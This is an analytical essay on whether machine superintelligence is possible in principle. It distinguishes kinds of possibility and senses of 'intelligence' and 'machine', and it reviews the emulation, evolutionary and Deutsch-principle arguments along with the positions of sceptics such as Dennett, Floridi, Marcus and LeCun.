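# Is machine superintelligence possible in principle? What philosophers deny and what they dispute

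## What is being asked when we ask whether machine superintelligence is possible?

Machine superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The idea is almost as old as the field. In 1955 four American researchers conjectured, in a proposal that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

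Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about whether machine superintelligence is possible. "Superintelligence", "machine" and "possible" each have more than one meaning in this literature, so a writer can reject the possibility under one set of meanings and accept it under another. The common assertion that no thinker has seriously denied that superintelligence is possible, and that the only dispute is over when it will come, is therefore several claims.

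### How far beyond us

Good meant a machine that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for slightly less: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing comedy would not meet Good's definition but could meet Bostrom's. AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, meets neither because it can only play one board game. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they are not intellects and cannot hold a conversation in real time.

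In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine a little better than Einstein at everything would therefore count as AI+ but fall well short of AI++.

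Some doubts concern only the top of the scale, so it helps to keep its levels separate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day stall AI research, and that the same obstacle may limit human intelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, quotes him as saying that computers might in that case become as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, and still be nothing like a superintelligence. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody yet knows enough to do more than guess.

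Two people could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they disagree about whether speed counts. Chalmers stipulates that going faster, with no other relevant change, does not make a system more intelligent. An emulation of an average person's brain simulates its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than the original, it would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours, but by Chalmers's standard it would be no more intelligent. Bostrom's book, however, as Brundage describes it, lists sped-up emulations among the routes to vastly greater than human intelligence.

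The definitions have enough in common for this report to treat superintelligence as intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds in nearly every domain. Human-level AI is an artificial system at least as capable as an average person across the range of intellectual tasks. Many writers use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean something close to human-level AI, though usage varies. These definitions assume that intelligence can be compared between very different systems. Chalmers acknowledges that this is an assumption, and some critics reject it.

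### Four things "possible" can mean

Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the question in a conversation that Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett complained that philosophers spend too much time on possibilities that will never become actual. His example was a bridge across the Atlantic, which he said we could build but are not going to. The example helps separate four questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "possible".

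*Logical or conceptual possibility* requires only that a description contain no contradiction. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland is possible in this sense, but a bridge that joins the two shores without touching either is not. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to superintelligence on conceptual grounds, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

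*Physical possibility* also requires consistency with the laws of nature. A bridge that carries cars to Newfoundland faster than light involves no contradiction, but relativity rules it out. An ordinary bridge there, however long, would violate no law of nature. When people say that something is "possible in principle", they usually mean that neither logic, nor the concepts involved, nor the laws of nature rule it out.

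*Practical possibility* depends on whether people could do something with methods and resources they could come to have. To build the bridge, they would have to anchor a roadway in kilometres of stormy water and find the steel and the money. An engineer who says that this will always be beyond us is not claiming that the laws of physics rule it out.

*Arrival by a given date* is a matter of forecasting. Dennett predicted that the bridge would not be built in a hundred years or in a thousand, because it would cost too much and be a foolish endeavour. He could be right, and the bridge would still be possible in principle. Chalmers notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast was wrong, but we can infer little from this alone about whether such a machine can exist.

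The borders between these four are less clear than they look in the bridge example. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A worldwide ban on AI research would therefore not refute his conclusion, because people would still have the capacity and would only be declining to use it. But he concedes that the line is blurry, because a shortage of resources might keep people from exercising a capacity or might mean that they never had it. If the world held too little steel for the bridge, for example, it is unclear whether we would say that people could build it.

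Physical and practical possibility are harder to tell apart. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions a computer would need to model a complex system such as the brain, though they do not take the workings of such a system to be "uncomputable once known". They trace this failure to mathematics itself, which in their view can model such systems only partially, so they mean something stronger than a practical obstacle. A reader therefore has to look at the reason a writer gives for calling AGI impossible to tell which kind of impossibility is meant.

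### Doing and understanding

Intelligence can refer to what a system does or to what goes on in it. In the *capability sense*, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it gets results, such as proving theorems, designing drugs or winning negotiations. In the *mental sense*, it must also really understand, think or be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience.

Chalmers defines intelligence in the capability sense for his argument. He measures it wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, because he thinks systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Bostrom's definition also leaves consciousness open. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in the mental sense, for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that writers usually distinguish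 AGI from strong AI.

Questions about superintelligence are easily confused with questions about machine consciousness. The organisers of the Brooklyn event had asked about superintelligence, and Chalmers answered that it is possible, though not in the next twenty or fifty years. Dennett, according to Brockman's transcript, said that *conscious* AI is possible, because we are conscious and are "robots made of robots made of robots". He may well have thought superintelligence possible too, but that is a separate claim. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports a median estimate of 90% for the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. This is not an estimate about superintelligence, since a machine might have experiences without being very intelligent, or outthink everyone without having any experiences.

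Three positions in the philosophy of mind recur in this dispute. *Materialism* is the view that minds are wholly physical. *Dualism* is the view that some aspect of the mind, usually consciousness, is not physical. Cartesian dualism adds that this nonphysical part acts on the brain and so affects what people do. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, not by the material it is made of. On this view, pain could occur in silicon if something there played the role that pain plays in us.

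Whether a philosopher is a materialist or a dualist does not determine their view on superintelligence. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, yet he defends the argument that superintelligence is coming. Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists but deny that machines will reach even human-level intelligence.

### What counts as a machine

Most people who ask whether a machine could be superintelligent picture a digital computer. The standard mathematical model of a digital computer is the *Turing machine*, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Real computers differ from the model mainly in having limited memory. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Landgrebe and Smith summarise, a Turing machine can compute anything that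 an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In this narrow sense, the question is whether the right program could make a Turing machine superintelligent.

In a much wider sense, a machine is any artefact, whatever people make it from and whether or not it runs a program. Bostrom's definition allows for a digital computer, a network of computers, or "cultured cortical tissue", meaning brain cells grown in a laboratory. Chalmers insists that an artificial intelligence need not be a computational system. He also calls the human brain a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, like every other organ.

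Whether the physicist Roger Penrose's argument counts against machine intelligence depends on which sense we choose. He argues that no computation can reproduce human thinking, which makes him a critic of machine intelligence in the narrow sense. But Chalmers points out that Penrose takes the brain to be a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. If the brain does work this way, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes, and Penrose's argument would not count against it.

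Even the wide sense has limits. Chalmers stipulates that a person with computing hardware implanted in the brain counts as artificial, but he is less sure about enhancements that leave the person wholly biological. Genetic engineering might one day produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive. They would be superintelligent but not machines, so their existence would not formally settle whether machine superintelligence is possible.

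### The claim under test

The computer scientist Stuart Russell came close to the popular claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He was objecting to a report from AI100, an organisation that studies the future of the field, which had described superhuman robots as not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. His statement is narrower than the popular claim because it covers only AI researchers. He says himself that claims of impossibility "are not new", but he was surprised to hear them from people who work on AI.

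Russell's reply to the report is narrower still. He asks what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". He is asking about physical possibility, about artefacts of any kind, and about intelligence in the sense of capability. Someone who thinks digital computers will never understand anything could therefore agree with him without changing their view.

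With two levels of ability (human-level and far beyond), four kinds of possibility, two senses of intelligence and two of "machine", the popular claim has thirty-two readings. Most of them have never interested anybody. These are the ones that people argue over:

| No thinker has seriously denied that… | To deny it, one would have to hold that… |
|---|---|
| the idea of a machine far more intelligent than us makes sense | "far more intelligent" has no clear meaning across such different systems |
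| some artefact, of whatever material, could far outperform the best people in nearly every domain | no artefact that the laws of nature allow could do so |
| a digital computer could do so | no program could produce such performance |
| machines could go far past the human level, if they can reach it | a ceiling lies at or near our own level |
| such a machine could really understand, think or be conscious | performance of that kind can never bring a mind with it |
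| people could one day build one | the necessary knowledge or resources will always be out of reach |
| people will build one by a stated date, say 2100 | the work will take longer, or people will choose not to do it |

Denying some readings commits a person to more than denying others does. A digital computer is an artefact, so anyone who denies that any artefact could be superintelligent must also deny that a computer could be. But a person can deny it of computers without denying it of all artefacts, as Penrose does. Denying that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 commits a person to nothing about the other rows.

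"Seriously" also needs a careful definition. If denying the possibility is enough to show that someone is not serious, the claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. A fair test should count anyone who has publicly argued for the denial with reasons that other specialists have thought worth answering, but not someone who only raises a doubt, as Bengio did. Since the claim is about what people have held, a single argued denial is enough to refute it, even if the argument is bad. Whether machine superintelligence is in fact possible is a separate question, which depends on how good the arguments are.

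## What are the arguments that it is possible?

Most arguments for the possibility of machine superintelligence start by arguing that a machine could match an ordinary person. Chalmers gives two such arguments, one from brain emulation and one from evolution. The physicist David Deutsch gives another, based on a principle about what computers can simulate. All three rely on the fact that human-level intelligence already exists in human brains, which raises the question of what would stop people from making something that does the same work.

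### Emulating a brain

Chalmers builds the emulation argument on three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries.

Chalmers argues for the first premise from biology. Every other organ looks like a system of parts that obey laws, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. The second premise rests on the claims that a simulation can follow a machine's microphysical processes, the behaviour of its smallest parts, as closely as we like, and that a simulation that follows them closely enough emulates the machine. The third premise is nearly true by definition. An emulation approximately reproduces a person's patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers measures intelligence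 by behaviour, so an emulation of an average person would be about as intelligent as an average person.

Chalmers states the argument as a forecast. The second premise can be much weaker if the aim is only to show that human-level AI is possible in principle. It need only say that no law of nature rules out an emulation, however long it might take to make one. A philosophy lecture from the University of Notre Dame defends roughly this version, on the ground that it is "hard to believe" that duplicating a brain's functions in a computer is impossible in principle. This is not a proof, since there could be an obstacle that nobody has noticed, but it gives anyone who thinks there is one a reason to identify it, and several people have tried.

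Some reject the first premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, shows that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Cartesian dualists also reject the premise, because they think something nonphysical helps drive the brain. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against them but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

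The second premise has more opponents. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in 1972, and Penrose, in 1994, argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human cognitive activity. Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote a commentary on Chalmers's paper, held that human minds are more powerful than any Turing machine and that AI can never exceed a Turing machine's power. Landgrebe and Smith reject the premise because they think nobody can obtain the models that an emulation would need.

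Searle and the philosopher Ned Block accept, at least for the sake of argument, that we could emulate a brain. They deny the third premise because they think the emulation would not necessarily have a mind or be intelligent. Their objection is about intelligence in the mental sense, so it does not count against Chalmers's conclusion, which is only about capability.

Chalmers's reply to Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose relies on the wide sense of "machine", in which an AI need not be a computational system. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but he allowed that it might be a mechanical system of another sort, such as a connectionist network, in which many simple connected units produce behaviour without explicit rules. If so, engineers could build an artificial system of that sort. The same answer applies to Penrose's nonalgorithmic quantum processes. In a 2012 reply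 to his commentators, Chalmers gave the same answer to Bringsjord's claim that humans can do more than a Turing machine. If they can, and they are natural systems, then some natural processes can do more than a Turing machine, and he sees no obvious reason why people could not use those processes.

This reply preserves the claim that some artefact could match us, but not the claim that a digital computer could. Chalmers supports the second premise by appealing to simulation, and if Penrose is right, no computer simulation will reproduce what the brain does.

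Other commentators worried that an emulated brain would leave something out. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answers that if a body and a culture are necessary for intelligence, engineers can provide them. They could put the system in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain, which would require more computing power. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objects that to design something more intelligent than ourselves we would first need complete knowledge of our own psychology. Emulation has an advantage over other routes here, because a person can copy a thing without understanding it. Chalmers suggests that researchers might emulate a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the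 copy.

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex for us to emulate any time soon. Chalmers responded with a rough schedule: until the end of this century to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". But even if the work took ten thousand years, emulation would still be possible in principle.

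### What evolution did without a designer

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can too. Engineers have foresight and intelligence, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find the same argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared it to the history of flight. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

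Chalmers clarifies the first premise by rewriting it to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes that evolution had supernatural help or needed extraordinary luck will reject this. An opponent of the second premise might say that intelligence came from a history too complex to duplicate. Plotnitsky raised a similar worry, and Chalmers replied that artificial evolution need not repeat the history of life, because any process that ends in an intelligent system will do. He would be surprised if the necessary complexity were out of reach, but he has no conclusive argument that it is within reach.

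We can't dismiss the objection from luck just by pointing out that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. On Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. On Hard Intelligence, the process needs so much luck that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life succeeds. Whichever hypothesis is true, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Similarly, if only lottery winners could wonder how easy it is to win, each would remember winning, but none could work out the odds from that memory alone. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions that allow us to observe anything also restrict what we can observe.

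How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

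According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some relevant class, such as the people in the rooms. After heads, everyone is in a low-numbered room, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself in a low-numbered room is therefore a hundred times as likely after heads as after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number then exactly cancels the advantage for tails, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

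If we apply only the Self-Sampling Assumption to evolution, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, we should multiply the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because there would be that many times more planets with observers like us if that hypothesis were true. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh such a factor, and some philosophers object to settling a biological question with so little biological evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

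Those who rely on the Self-Sampling Assumption need evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved elsewhere on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. So getting from primitive nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably did not take extraordinary luck, unless the luck lay in something that all these animals had already inherited. The nervous system itself evolved only once, and no other living species has reached our level of intelligence. The second fact is only weak evidence that reaching our level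 took extraordinary luck, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have driven many species to extinction.

The timing of evolution is another clue. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks in sequence, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In the successful attempts, each hard lock takes about the same time to pick, however hard it is, because burglars who took longer ran out of time. The time left at the end tends to be about as long as the time spent on one hard lock. A burglar who finishes with a fifth of the hour left has therefore probably not picked a hundred hard locks.

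Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and may have about another billion before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation of what this timing implies if intelligence requires seven steps so improbable that each would usually take longer than the planet's habitable life. Only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would then have done so as early as Earth did. Hundreds of such steps would be very hard to reconcile with this timing, and probably no more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But this limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could still have been arbitrarily improbable.

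Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. They are less hopeful that we could produce AI by rerunning evolution on computers. They put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating that many over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within one year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. At the rate computers were then improving, they would barely reach the bottom of the range after another century. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

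Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the Self-Indication Assumption, gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" in his 2012 reply because he considered the doubts about complexity and selection serious. He relied mainly on the emulation argument and pointed out that one sound argument for human-level AI is enough.

For possibility in principle, I think he concedes more than he has to.

Even if true, Hard Intelligence would not show that an artefact with human-level intelligence is physically impossible, because the luck it involves is luck in finding a design. If only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> found the design, the design would still exist and the laws of nature would still permit it. Rarity would make it less likely that people could invent intelligence from scratch, which is a question of practical possibility, but engineers would not need to repeat the search because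 they have billions of working examples to study.

### Deutsch's principle

The emulation argument depends on the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as we like. The Church-Turing thesis does not establish this, although people often assume it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis concerns "effective" methods, which consist of a finite number of exact instructions. One example is long division, which a clerk can do correctly without any insight into why it works. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. It leaves open whether a clerk with enough paper could reproduce everything a brain or a thunderstorm does. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of the view that minds are computations cite the thesis as though it gave them a mathematical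 proof.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist, including brains and thunderstorms. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer and the system indistinguishable as black boxes, so that when we prepare both in corresponding ways and make corresponding measurements, every possible result has the same probability. A computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on the state of a finite part, and someone could write down the rule for the change in full.

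An ordinary Turing machine cannot meet this standard. In classical physics, a pendulum can start from any of a continuum of angles. Each input to a Turing machine is finite, so all possible inputs can be arranged in a list, but no list can include every point on a continuum. Most starting angles therefore have no exact input, and the machine can only approximate them. Also, as Deutsch says, classical physics is false. Quantum systems show correlations between separate measurements, and the physicist John Bell proved that no classical system can reproduce these correlations under the same conditions.

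Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose bits can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with only finitely many fully distinguishable states). It can only approximate a perfectly isolated system, though as accurately as we like. But the laws of thermodynamics imply that no real system is perfectly isolated, and the simulation can be exact for systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

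Deutsch's result does not imply that human-level AI would need a quantum computer. His machine computes the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, and an ordinary computer can calculate the probability of everything it might do, though perhaps extremely slowly. Deutsch needed a quantum computer because he demanded perfect simulation, but the emulation argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

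Deutsch also did not claim to have proved that the principle holds in nature. He says we have no reason, before investigating, to assume that physical laws keep within the limits of algorithms. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop, but a physical theory might predict that some device could. We could test such a theory. If the device indicated that a program would never stop, and the program stopped when run on an ordinary computer, the theory would be wrong. In Deutsch's view, even arithmetic is computable only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

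He compared the principle to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either one directly, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. His proof shows that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that whether every finite system in the universe obeys it "must remain open" until physicists know more about the universe's possible states and how they change. He found some encouragement in the physics of black holes, which suggests that a region enclosed by a surface of a given area can have only finitely many distinguishable states. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* cites the philosopher Jack Copeland for the view that processes beyond the reach of any Turing machine are physically possible.

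In a later essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch wrote that "AGI must be possible" because of the universality of computation, which means that a computer can in principle emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. He no longer asks for perfect emulation, and the argument doesn't need it. But he now calls universality "a deep property of the laws of physics", though in 1985 he had called it an open question. His "must" is only as strong as the evidence for that property. He also said that the field had made no progress at all in six decades, and according to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* he thought it needed a philosophical breakthrough.

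Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the argument, set it out in three steps. The brain is a finite physical system. Physical laws govern how its state changes over time. Deutsch's principle then implies that a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes as precisely as we like. A Cartesian dualist would deny that the brain's behaviour depends on physical laws alone. Penrose accepts that it does but must reject the principle, since Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture which modern physics does not support. They also repeat their point that the necessary models are unobtainable, since a model of a brain would have to cover roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles.

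The physics argument is therefore not fully independent of the emulation argument. Chalmers relies on an approximate form of Deutsch's principle when he says that simulations can follow microphysical processes as closely as we like. If nature violates this approximate principle in a way that matters to the brain, both arguments fail for digital computers. The evolutionary argument could still hold, because it does not specify what kind of machine the engineers would build. But all three fail if the brain depends on something nonphysical that people can neither emulate nor create.

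### Why they stop at the human level

Even if all these arguments succeed, they establish at most that human-level AI is possible. A faithful emulation of an average person has the intelligence of an average person, and Chalmers says that beyond a certain point, improving the emulation would not make it more intelligent. He compares this to ordinary reproduction, which is how we now produce human-level intelligence. "If we have better sex", he writes, it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses. Evolution has not produced anything far more intelligent than us that could serve as proof. Deutsch's principle implies that a computer could simulate a superintelligent physical system if such a system can exist, but it does not establish that one can.

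Chalmers needs a separate argument to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he calls AI++. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that there was little reason to think AI++ possible. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers conceded, "I do not have a knockdown argument that AI++ is possible." But he said he would find it extremely surprising if evolution, wandering through a vast space of possible computations, had come close to the limit of what they can do. He has since written on his web page of *papers on AI and computation* that the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well".

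## Do sceptics deny that it is possible, or only that it will happen soon?

A person can be a thorough sceptic about superintelligence without disputing any of these arguments. Someone who expects it to take another three hundred years is a sceptic, and so is someone who thinks it would be a waste of money, but neither denies that it is possible. To test the popular claim, we need to know which sceptics think it is impossible.

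Sceptical statements come in at least five kinds, and for each there is a question that helps to identify it:

| What the sceptic claims | A question that tests for it |
|---|---|
| It cannot exist | Would the objection stand even if people had unlimited time and money and could use any method or material? |
| This method will not reach it | Would the objection disappear if engineers switched to another method? |
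| It will not come soon | If we took the date out of the statement, would any objection be left? |
| It will never be worth building | If someone handed us a working design, would the sceptic agree that it would work but advise against building it? |
| Nothing could meet the definition | Could anything, including a human being, do what the definition demands? |

Sceptics deny that superintelligence is possible in principle only if they claim that it cannot exist. Some people also call it impossible because they define it in a way that nothing could satisfy, but this leaves open what machines could do. One person may make several of these claims at once, so it is safer to classify individual statements than the people who make them.

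Dreyfus, who is famous for his attacks on AI, objected to the use of explicit rules as a method, not to every possible machine.

### What Dennett and Chalmers disagreed about

Neither Chalmers nor Dennett argued that superintelligence is impossible, though that was the question in the title of their 2019 conversation in Brooklyn. Chalmers said that the minds of the about one hundred billion people who have lived fill only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. He said that learning, artificial evolution and eventually AI systems that design other AI systems would let us explore more of it. According to Brockman's transcript, Dennett replied that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said, though he would put the emphasis elsewhere.

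Dennett called conscious AI "possible in principle, absolutely no secret ingredients, but we're not going to see it". Most of his reasons concerned whether it would be worth the trouble. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he expected the artificial ones to be "not so wonderful". He wanted AI systems to be tools rather than colleagues, because a colleague must be able to take moral responsibility for decisions. He also disliked the idea of agents that we could back up and restore, since they would be invulnerable in a way that people are not.

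He also said that people who thought autonomous AI was coming soon were "just wrong", because "orders of magnitude of difficulty" stood in the way. He rated Watson, IBM's question-answering system, at a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and thought that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work. This implies that enough work would succeed. AI has since advanced by methods very different from Watson's, so we can learn little from his estimate about how far away such an agent is now.

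Chalmers doubted that people would hold back from building autonomous AI. Navigation software at first only showed drivers a route, but Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself. He expected armies and financial firms to remove people from decision-making in the same way, because the machines would be faster. Dennett did not explain how anyone would prevent this. He said that if market pressure did make autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

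His comparison with a bridge across the Atlantic is weak on this point. A half-built bridge earns no tolls, but companies can sell AI systems that fall far short of superintelligence and use the income to build better ones. They might therefore reach superintelligence without anyone deciding that the whole project was worth its cost.

Stuart Russell sent in a question asking Dennett whether agents could be arbitrarily competent and yet not conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious "in any interesting way". His prediction that we will never see conscious AI therefore doesn't rule out unconscious machines that outperform us at everything.

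### Logically possible but "utterly implausible"

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi mocks two camps as rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future and may dominate us. AItheists, among whom he counts Searle, believe they can prove that real AI cannot exist. Floridi thinks both are mistaken: "True AI is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible."

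Floridi used almost the same words in his 2016 *Aeon* essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, as quoted by the blog New Savanna (2017). The summary under the essay's title keeps only the second half of the thought, so a reader who stopped there could easily mistake him for an AItheist.

Floridi concedes that superintelligence is logically possible, but he thinks this amounts to little. He points out that there is also no contradiction in supposing that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you ten million dollars. His concession leaves open whether the laws of nature permit superintelligence.

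But his objection is mainly about timing. His reason for finding true AI implausible is that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. That doesn't show that the laws of nature forbid it, since nobody knew how to engineer an aeroplane in 1700 either. Such ignorance is a good reason to expect a long wait, but it can end, and engineers sometimes succeed without the understanding that seemed necessary.

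Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, and promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. The competition was based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. No program won the medal, but a correct forecast for three years is very weak evidence about what can ever exist.

Floridi's examples of true AI are film characters with minds, such as HAL 9000 and C-3PO. He accepts that mindless machines do more and more things better than we do, and compares them to a dishwasher, which can outdo a person at washing dishes without thinking better. This view sets no limit on how many tasks such machines could take over. If one of them outdid us at every intellectual task, Floridi could still say that true AI had not arrived.

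### Doubts about a method

Much recent scepticism concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text to predict what comes next. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the results have been disappointing because the underlying technology is unreliable. The full title adds that ChatGPT "probably never will be" what people hoped. That prediction is about ChatGPT, however, and Marcus has long recommended a different approach, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning about symbols.

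Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a similar view. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). He is working on other designs that he thinks have a better chance, so he presumably believes the goal is reachable.

If Marcus and LeCun are both right about language models, that does not affect whether superintelligence is possible. Someone in 1900 who said that no balloon would ever reach the Moon was right, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could. If critics of a method turned out to be wrong about it, machines would reach the human level sooner than the critics expected, but the critics would have no reason to change their minds about what is possible in principle.

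Some titles sound more absolute, such as *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, in which the computer scientist Tim Dettmers approaches the subject from "the physical reality of computation". If the obstacle is the cost of chips and electricity, a different technology might avoid it. To show that AGI is impossible, an argument from physics would have to identify an obstacle that applies to every physical system. No such obstacle can exist if AGI means human-level intelligence and the brain is a physical system, because the brain already achieves this on about twenty watts.

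### A definition that nothing could meet

The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* (2025) starts from ChatGPT's definition of AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". One such task is speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers. ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025. The essayist expects it to be competent by 2027, but does not think this will be enough for AGI.

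The essayist concludes that people could never have AGI, or that any announcement of it would be arbitrary, because however many intellectual tasks a machine masters, there will always be more. For example, people in some village might speak in a way so close to the border between Karakalpak and its neighbours that nobody has decided which language it is. Speaking as they do is an intellectual task that the machine has not learned. Families and couples have private languages too. Five-year-old twins may call cows "bows", and lovers may tell each other that they are "cleepy".

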